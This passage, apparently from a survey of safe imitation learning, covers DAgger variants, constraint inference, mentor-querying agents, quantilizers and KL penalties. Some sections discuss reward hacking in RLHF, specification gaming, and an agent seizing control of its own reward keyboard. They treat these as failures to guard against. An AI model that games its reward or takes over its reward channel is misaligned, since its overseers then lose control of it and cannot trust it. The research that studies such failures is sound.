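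These gains probably don't contradict Foster and colleagues' proof that no interactive method improves on log-loss cloning across all problems when the learner uses the same policy at every step. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, but the kart's controller steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, which could hardly reproduce a person's steering.

DAgger's second step is awkward when the goal is to avoid catastrophes, because it runs an untrusted policy to find out where that policy fails. A simulated kart that falls off the track is put back on it, but a real car can't be reset that way.

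### Gates that hand back control

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) describes SafeDAgger, a method meant to keep DAgger's benefits without the crashes. SafeDAgger adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering is close to what a trusted reference policy would do. If the predicted difference is too large, the reference policy drives, and only those situations become new training examples.

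In a racing simulator, a policy trained only by cloning completed its laps on three unseen tracks without crashing when it used the gate. The reference policy drove about 7 percent of the time on an empty road and 11 percent in traffic. After three rounds of training, the learner drove perfectly without the gate.

The gate has weaknesses that may not have shown up in the simulator. It compares only steering angles, so it doesn't check whether the learner fails to brake. It also uses features from the learner's own network, so if the network misses a hazard, the gate's input may not include it either. A related method, EnsembleDAgger, trains several copies of the learner and lets them act only when their outputs agree.

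In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the learner drive until a human expert judges that it is entering a dangerous situation. The expert takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and the learner trains on these recoveries. This also gives better data than DAgger, under which people steer poorly because the car doesn't respond to them.

Kelly and colleagues tested three methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. But each policy drove only about a kilometre. With no collisions over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is still about three per kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as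 a reason for further tests.

HG-DAgger records how much an ensemble of networks disagrees each time the human intervenes, and uses the later interventions to set a disagreement threshold. In a larger simulated test, the finished policy had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in situations below the threshold as when it started above it. A learner could use such a threshold to decide when to ask a mentor for help. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that human gating works only where a person can notice danger and react in time.

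### Constraints on a copied policy

Some of a copied policy's errors are easy to rule out in advance. If an engineer knows that closing the valve fast is dangerous, a programmer can set that action's probability to zero and rescale the others. For systems without randomness, Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also forbid any action that leads to a state where every action is forbidden, and repeat this until nothing changes. Otherwise, the learner could obey every rule and still reach a state with no permitted action.

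Writing down every constraint is slow and error-prone. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations may already reflect such constraints. If the expert passed up a more rewarding course of action, a constraint may have ruled it out.

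Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this idea into an algorithm for planning paths:

1. Take a safe demonstration and compute its cost, such as its length.
2. Sample cheaper paths between the same endpoints that obey the known physics and control limits.
3. Conclude that each cheaper path breaks an unknown constraint somewhere.
4. Divide the space into cells and find a labelling in which every demonstration stays in safe cells and every cheaper path crosses at least one unsafe cell.

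Many ways of labelling cells safe or unsafe may fit the demonstrations. If the method's assumptions hold, any cell that all of these labellings mark unsafe is guaranteed to be unsafe, so the method can recover part of the forbidden region.

The expert need not be perfect if we know a limit on how much worse her path can be than the best permitted one. Suppose her path takes 12 minutes, and we know this is at most 20 percent longer than the best permitted path. The best permitted path then takes at least 10 minutes, so any path under 10 minutes must be forbidden. Paths of 10 to 12 minutes could be either permitted or forbidden. In Chou and colleagues' simulations, a few demonstrations were enough to recover unsafe regions for several kinds of motion.

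Scobee and Sastry use probabilities instead. They assume an expert who usually, but not always, chooses well, so that a run τ with return R(τ) has probability

P(τ) = exp( βR(τ) ) / Z

where β measures how reliably the expert pursues reward and Z is the sum of exp( βR ) over all permitted runs. Forbidding a run removes it from Z, which makes the remaining runs likelier. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarizes their search, which starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

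They also applied the method to recordings of people walking. They inferred the reward from walks through an empty space and used later walks to detect a new obstacle.

### "Forbidden" and "not thought of"

In the pump example, inferring constraints can go wrong if the learner's model leaves out burst pipes and therefore gives both closing actions a payoff of 0.95. Under this model, with β = 10, a typical operator would close the valve 98 percent of the time. The 1,000 records contain no closings, so forbidding both actions makes each record about 43 times as likely.

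The method correctly forbids closing fast, but it also wrongly forbids closing slowly, which the operator may never have considered. The records would be the same whether the operator avoided an action because it was dangerous or never thought of it. Kim and colleagues note that this makes the problem ill-posed and typically leads to constraints forbidding everything the expert didn't do. A learner that follows such constraints is safe but gains little over cloning.

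Demonstrations of several tasks narrow down the constraints. A robot arm may have no reason to reach into a cupboard while making a sandwich, but if an expert reaches into it while clearing the table, the cupboard can't be forbidden. Kim and colleagues report that their method for inferring constraints this way worked on simulated robots. If the expert overlooks an option in every task, though, the demonstrations can't show that it is allowed.

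The opposite error, missing a real constraint, is more dangerous. An expert has no reason to take an action that is both harmful and unrewarding, so the fact that she avoids it is weak evidence of a constraint. If the model had given fast closing a payoff of 0.1, forbidding it would have made the records barely more likely, so the search would probably not have added the constraint. A later task might reward closing the valve quickly, and the learner would then have no rule against it. Similarly, a cell that Chou and colleagues' method doesn't mark as unsafe may still be unsafe, so a cautious planner should not treat it as safe.

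All these inferences also require a known reward. If the reward omits something the expert cares about, such as comfort, the learner will mistake her preference for a prohibition. The pump's operator isn't near-optimal either, since he mostly vents a little when venting a lot would earn more reward. A single demonstration that breaks a rule prevents Scobee and Sastry's method from learning that rule.

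Constraints are also harder to infer in systems where actions have random outcomes, because an expert may avoid a permitted shortcut along a cliff for fear of slipping. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to such systems by estimating the expert's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

### Adding a penalty for collisions

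In driving, the most important constraints are no mystery, so a learner can receive them as penalties and take the rest of its behaviour from human drivers. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximizes

(expected return) + λ × (average log-probability of the human drivers' actions)

The reward only penalizes coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. Imitation and the reward both guide the policy where demonstrations are plentiful, but the reward dominates in unfamiliar situations. The learner trained in a simulator, so its collisions harmed nobody.

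Lu and colleagues split the driving into ten-second segments and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. They used a separate model to rank segments by the risk of a collision or near miss. The table gives simulated results for policies trained on the riskiest tenth of segments. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the distance the human driver covered.

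| Method | Failures, riskiest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the riskiest segments, the combined method failed 55 percent less often than cloning and 38 percent less often than the better imitation method. An explicit penalty should help most in these segments, because demonstrations of near-collisions are rare. Across all segments, the better imitation method had slightly fewer failures than the combined method, but the difference was within the variation between training runs.

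The combined policy also drove a shorter distance, which may explain some of its safety. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large rise in failures.

The simulator probably exaggerates the combined policy's failures, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of the two best methods. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed car hit the policy's car after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 for the imitation method. The combined policy clipped other objects 8 times, compared with 16 for the imitation method. The reward had no term for lanes, and straying into another lane caused 7 of the combined policy's collisions but none of the imitation method's.

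A failure rate of 2.81 percent per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes. Even if the simulator caused a third of those failures, the policy would still fail about once every nine minutes.

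## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations

A learner that has only demonstrations must guess what to do in situations they don't cover, but a learner with a mentor can ask for help. The mentor chooses the action for that step, and the learner observes the choice. For example, an engineer who sometimes closes the pump's valve slowly can show the learner this action, which is missing from its 1,000 records.

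A learner that always asks its mentor what to do is as safe as the mentor but saves the mentor no work. Most of the theory is therefore about rules that keep the learner about as safe as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so the agent can work in environments where no situation ever recurs. Each model has a prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The agent keeps a similar list of models of the mentor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step the agent does the following:

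1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover more than a share β of the total probability.
2. For every policy, find the lowest value it has under any of these models. Pick the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and compute the value the mentor would achieve if both were true.
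4. Let the mentor act if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose three models of the pump have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the second predicts that closing the valve slowly bursts the pipe. At β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and leaves the valve open. At β = 0.85, it considers only the first and may close the valve.

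Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let w_E be the prior probability of a world-model that matches the true world until some event E happens and then pays zero reward forever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

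1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The proof relies on a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, so no earlier observation is evidence for one over the other. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes a different action or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

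Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognize it. But the designers have to choose β, and an elaborate event may have a tiny w_E. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the probability of failure below 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. The agent then considers very improbable models and asks the mentor for help more often. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which in practice could make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over.

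The mentor may still cause E, and after that the agent may cause it too. The agent could learn to close the valve slowly in this way. The theorem doesn't protect against a familiar action that occasionally turns out badly, such as venting a lot, which can wear out a seal.

A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

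Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent judges that plan by the model in which dissatisfied operators mean low reward, so it rates the plan poorly.

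These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The list of world-models can include every computable one, but then the agent's calculations become intractable. The performance results also don't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

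### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to an imitator that learns without rewards. The imitator keeps a list of possible demonstrator policies and considers only those with high enough posterior probability, with the cutoff controlled by a parameter α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

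For example, suppose one plausible policy vents a little with probability 0.7 and a lot with probability 0.3, while another uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it vents a little with probability 0.6 and a lot with probability 0.3. It asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

If the demonstrator's true policy is among those the imitator considers, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action by itself. When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. If the probability of asking is θ, an action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator alone, so the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. For actions that the demonstrator takes rarely, safety depends on θ falling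 quickly, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply over the run. If θ stayed at 0.01 for 1,000 steps, the limit for the whole run would be about 21,000 times the demonstrator's probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among those considered with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

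|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of actions. This forces θ towards zero, but the bound is very loose. With five actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it would let the imitator ask on each of the first 12 million billion steps.

The imitator did much better in a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible policies. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the simulation guaranteed that the true policy was among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator.

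The imitator, like a cloned policy, can't outperform its demonstrator, but it can serve as the trusted policy that a reward-seeking learner must stay close to.

### Few questions can mean near-certain catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues (2024) avoid Bayesian inference and ask how many questions a learner needs. Their payoff p(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step with action a in situation s, if none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize its chance over all T steps, which is the product

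p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(s_T, a_T)

The learner's regret is the same product for the mentor's actions minus the product for the learner's own actions. Both products use the situations the learner encounters.

To use the mentor's answers in new situations, the learner needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": an action that the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. Writing m(s) for the mentor's action in s, the assumption is

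| p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some constant L. An action that the mentor takes at 7.0 bar, for instance, should be nearly as safe as the mentor's choice at 7.1 bar.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

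Their proof places all situations on a line and cuts it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the learner can't infer which one from what it knows about other sections. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the risk changes gradually, as local generalization requires.

Suppose that L = 1 and that the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, with 10,000 sections. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it chooses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

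### Asking when there is no close precedent

The proof works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of a class's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class "vent if the pressure is above some level" has a VC dimension of 1. With this measure, the theorem also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region. The theorem doesn't need that requirement with a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

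Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give a weight to each of a finite set of policies that approximates the class.
2. On randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Look for a recorded situation close to the current one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is one, take the action. Otherwise, ask the mentor and record the answer.

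The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the search for a precedent limits how much each one adds to the risk. If the precedent is at most distance d away, that increase is at most Ld. As the planned number of steps grows, the learner uses a smaller distance limit, and both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

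A learner may avoid catastrophe but achieve little else. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore extended the result to rewards in environments where some errors are irreversible and nobody resets the learner. They now measured regret by comparing separate runs of the learner and the mentor from the same starting point. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner that lands in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven accumulates regret on every later step.

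The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. Let it see the answer on only about k random steps out of T. It then makes about T/k wrong predictions.
2. Add the rule of asking when there is no precedent within a distance d. The extra risk of catastrophe, summed over all steps, is then about d × T/k. The rule can cost about 1/dⁿ more questions, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, because it takes that many small regions to fill the space.
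3. Run the same algorithm, unchanged, in an environment with rewards. The total reward lost is at most about T times the extra risk of catastrophe.

The third reduction may seem surprising because a safe learner can still earn little. It works because the learner never observes payoffs, so the bound on extra risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The bound therefore still holds if "catastrophe" means drifting into states that the mentor would be less likely to reach. A learner that rarely drifts visits about the same states as the mentor, and the limit on wrong actions bounds the remaining loss in earnings.

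Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and d = T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra risk is

T^(−1/(n+1)) × T^(1/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2))

Multiplying by T gives a total loss of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which equals k. There are only about T^(n/(n+1)) questions about unfamiliar situations, so they don't change the exponent.

With n = 10 and a million steps, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) is about 530,000. The theorem therefore allows the learner to ask for help on 53 percent of the steps and still lose an average of 0.53 in reward per step, out of a maximum of 1. The table gives this percentage for other cases, again without constants and logarithms.

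| Dimensions | A million steps | A billion steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |

Reducing the share to 1 percent in ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. An earlier algorithm for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent, so the large number of steps comes from the number of dimensions rather than the danger of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from an offline dataset, so that the mentor's answers wouldn't have to cover the whole space. For the pump, the existing log could supply precedents for venting, and the engineer would only need to answer questions about situations the log doesn't cover.

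### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against the mentor, so a learner that matches a mediocre mentor has no regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead measures the learner against the best possible policy. This requires a mentor who, in every state, takes only actions that preserve the best long-run value and has at least a small fixed chance of taking an optimal action.

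Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It draws one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while before drawing again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every still-plausible hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. If not, the learner usually lets the mentor act.

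Suppose the pump's engineer, when asked, vents a little 70 percent of the time, vents a lot 29 percent of the time and closes the valve slowly 1 percent of the time. The engineer's policy has a value of about 0.53. Kosoy's learner would observe that the engineer sometimes closes the valve slowly and would eventually do this almost always, achieving a value of about 0.95.

The average shortfall from the optimal policy is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of questions to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, these terms are 0.1 and 10, but their coefficients grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, five actions and a mentor who acts optimally a tenth of the time, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.1 would require a planning horizon of more than 300 billion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also covers only finitely many states, whereas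 Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

### Mentors who are unsafe, slow or unaware of danger

A learner that matches its mentor also fails as often as the mentor does. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

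Kosoy's method is especially sensitive to the mentor's mistakes. If the engineer mistakenly closes the valve fast once in 10,000 decisions, the learner may treat fast closing as safe because it is something the mentor might do.

All four methods also assume that the mentor acts in the same time step in which the learner asks for help. A backup driver who has stopped watching the road may need several seconds to take over, and the car may crash before then. If the mentor is slow, the learner has to ask earlier or have a safe action it can take while it waits.

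Cohen and Hutter distinguish between a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes, as in HG-DAgger, and one who acts only when asked. A mentor who is watching may not notice that a long series of actions is leading to disaster, even though she would never carry out such a series herself. The pessimistic agent only needs her to act safely when asked, so she doesn't have to recognize danger in the agent's actions.

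The mentor must still act safely in whatever situation the agent hands over. An operator who has always kept the pressure below 6 bar may not know what to do at 9 bar. Kosoy's requirement that the mentor be safe in every state is therefore hard for a human to meet.

### Agents that ask too late

Practical systems have to use neural networks to judge whether a situation is unfamiliar, and some ask for help only after something has gone wrong. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tests a method called PAINT on simulated tasks. PAINT trains a network to recognize states that the learner can't leave on its own, such as when a robot has knocked an object off a table. When the network detects such a state, the learner asks a person to reset the scene.

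The person also labels the recorded states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so a binary search can find that first state in a run of 25,000 steps with about 15 labels. On two object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. In a maze task, the person labelled about 3,260 states to classify 200,000.

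PAINT saves human effort, but it learns which states are irreversible by entering them, so it suits only tasks where a person can undo the damage. In the maze, it learned faster when it took random actions after it predicted it was stuck, because it visited more irreversible states.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted agents to ask for help before making a mistake. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

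At first, the agent asked for help whenever it was less certain about its next action than it had usually been in training. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of certainty on 1,000 levels, and all of them gave better results than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unusual place.

A separate anomaly detector, which looked for unusual scenes, worked somewhat better than the measures of certainty. But for the same number of questions, asking at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than those measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many came early in the level, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

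Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two more networks to decide when to ask for help. Both far outperformed asking at random, but they were trained on the test levels, which a real operator usually couldn't do. The network that took the screen as input asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other network took only the agent's internal features as input. It asked more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4 percent) than when it was (6.1 percent), and mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

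Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably didn't represent the coin, because the agent could succeed in training just by running right. No measure of unfamiliarity based on those features could detect that the coin had moved. SafeDAgger's gate may have the same weakness. The finding also matters for the theorems of Plaut and colleagues, which assume that the learner can measure exactly how far each situation is from its precedents. If the features leave out the hazard, a dangerous situation can look identical to a safe one.

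*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for this problem, with simulated experts in several kinds of environment. The learner has no contact with the expert during training, and at test time it must decide when to hand over control in environments that differ from those in training.

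## Limiting catastrophe by staying close to a trusted policy

If no mentor is available while the learner runs, the learner can pursue reward on its own, with a limit on how far its behaviour departs from a trusted policy. The limit also guards against errors in the reward. Suppose the pump's reward leaves out burst pipes and is 0.95 for closing the valve fast. A learner that simply maximizes this reward closes the valve fast on every decision. Whether staying close to a careful operator prevents this depends on how one measures closeness.

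### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected reward.
2. Starting from the top, collect actions until they make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability. If the last action doesn't fit completely, count only the part that fits.
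3. Choose one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability that each contributed.

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the trusted policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-ranked action that the trusted policy ever takes.

Let D(a) be the trusted policy's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Step 3 divides each collected probability by q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

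Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if the cost function is unknown. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the same limit applies to the probability of catastrophe. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example that choosing from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution.

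Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this limit earns more expected reward. If a strategy took some action a with probability above D(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that action would exceed the limit. The best strategy therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and gives the rest none.

Suppose the pump's operator closes the valve fast by mistake once in a million decisions, and the reward is correct for every other action. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 vents a lot 97 percent of the time and vents a little 3 percent of the time. It closes the valve fast 3.3 times in a million. The average payoff rises from 0.53 to about 0.60, not counting damage from burst pipes.

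### Choosing q, and choosing more than once

A smaller q would barely improve the pump's payoff but would keep multiplying the risk. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer would close the valve fast once in a thousand decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where trusted distributions come from.

Repeated decisions weaken the limit. If a harm depends on ten decisions together, quantilizing each one separately with q = 0.3 can make that harm up to 169,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole runs of ten decisions caps the factor at 3.3, but leaves less room to improve each decision. If each decision instead adds to the harm independently of the others, quantilizing them separately multiplies the total by at most 3.3. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to tasks with many states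 and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

The guarantee also depends on the direction of the reward's errors. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes the demonstrations lose at most k on average from the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations may offset large hidden harms. A quantilizer might then keep the harms and drop the benefits, so the guarantee holds only for copying the demonstrations.

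Carey tested the idea on three games with deliberately flawed rewards by training networks to copy only the highest-scoring human runs. Hopper, for example, rewarded leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner that maximized this reward fell over. These quantilizers had better true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three games. Compared with copying every run, they did substantially better in Hopper, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The results give little support to the theory because only Video Pinball met the conditions of the guarantee.

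*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that chooses at random among states with high observed rewards. The agent's loss is close to zero if few states have corrupted rewards. But it must first visit every state, so it is unsuitable where some states are catastrophic.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score highly with that network. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) warns of reward hacking, in which a large model can quickly find shortcuts that raise its score while its true performance falls. The paper describes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model as the most common remedy.

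For a prompt x and possible answers y, the KL divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) )

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an answer is under the new policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward network trained, and it makes the policy pay for answers that the reference policy considered unlikely.

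*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives the optimal policy by setting the derivative of this objective to zero:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio grows exponentially with the reward, while a quantilizer caps it at 1/q. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the pump whose operator closes the valve quickly once in a million decisions.

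| Policy | Vents a lot | Closes fast | KL from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29% | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 97% | 3.3 in a million | 1.06 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 53% | 60 in a million | 0.12 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 75% | 0.28% | 0.48 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 67% | 27% | 3.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.7% | 99% | 13.7 |

At β = 0.05, the penalized policy is closer to the baseline in KL divergence than the quantilizer is, but it closes the valve fast about 850 times as often. The chance of this failure also rises abruptly as β falls, from 0.28 percent at β = 0.05 to 99 percent at β = 0.02.

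When rewards are bounded, a KL penalty does limit the density ratio to the exponential of the reward's range divided by β. The pump's rewards range from 0.45 to 0.95, so the limit at β = 0.05 is about 22,000. Lowering the limit to the quantilizer's 3.3 would require raising β to about 0.42, and the pump would then vent a lot only 34 percent of the time.

The KL penalty is safer when a harmful action earns no more than many acceptable ones. *Wrong the Same Way* proves that answers with equal rewards keep the relative shares they had in the reference model. Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's answers earn full marks, the rest earn nothing, and 1 in 50 of the full-mark answers cheats. With a very weak penalty, nearly every answer earns full marks and 1 in 50 still cheats, so cheating rises from 0.2 to 2 percent of all answers but can't rise further. This result describes the exact optimum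 for each prompt. In practice, one network answers all prompts, which according to the paper can either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

### What one nat allows

Developers often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target. The worst case then depends on how far a given amount of KL can raise the probability of a rare event. If the event has probability ε under the trusted policy, raising it to p requires a KL divergence of at least

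p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) )

For ε of one in a million and p = 9.5 percent, the two terms are 1.09 and −0.09, which add up to 1. A budget of 1 nat therefore allows the probability of catastrophe to rise from one in a million to 9.5 percent.

A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also has a KL divergence of 1 nat, because every action it takes is 2.7 times as likely as before and the logarithm of 2.7 is 1. With this quantilizer, the probability of the same catastrophe is at most 2.7 in a million, which is about 35,000 times lower.

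The difference arises because KL bounds the average log of the probability ratio, while a quantilizer bounds the largest ratio. A catastrophe that becomes 95,000 times as likely has a log ratio of only 11.5, and the average weights this by the catastrophe's new probability. Keeping that probability below 10 in a million would require a KL limit of about 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

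Some other measures are worse than KL divergence. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Limiting this distance to 0.1 would let the pump burst 10 percent of the time even if the trusted operator never closed the valve fast. A finite KL divergence prevents this because any action that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible.

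### When the trusted policy is a copy

In practice, the reference policy is usually a network that has learned to predict human behaviour, not the humans' own policy. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to this copy without being close to the human. Suppose the operator never closes the valve fast, but the copy does so once in a thousand decisions. The KL divergence of the operator from the copy is only 0.001, so the copy looks accurate. A new policy identical to the copy has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite one from the operator. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

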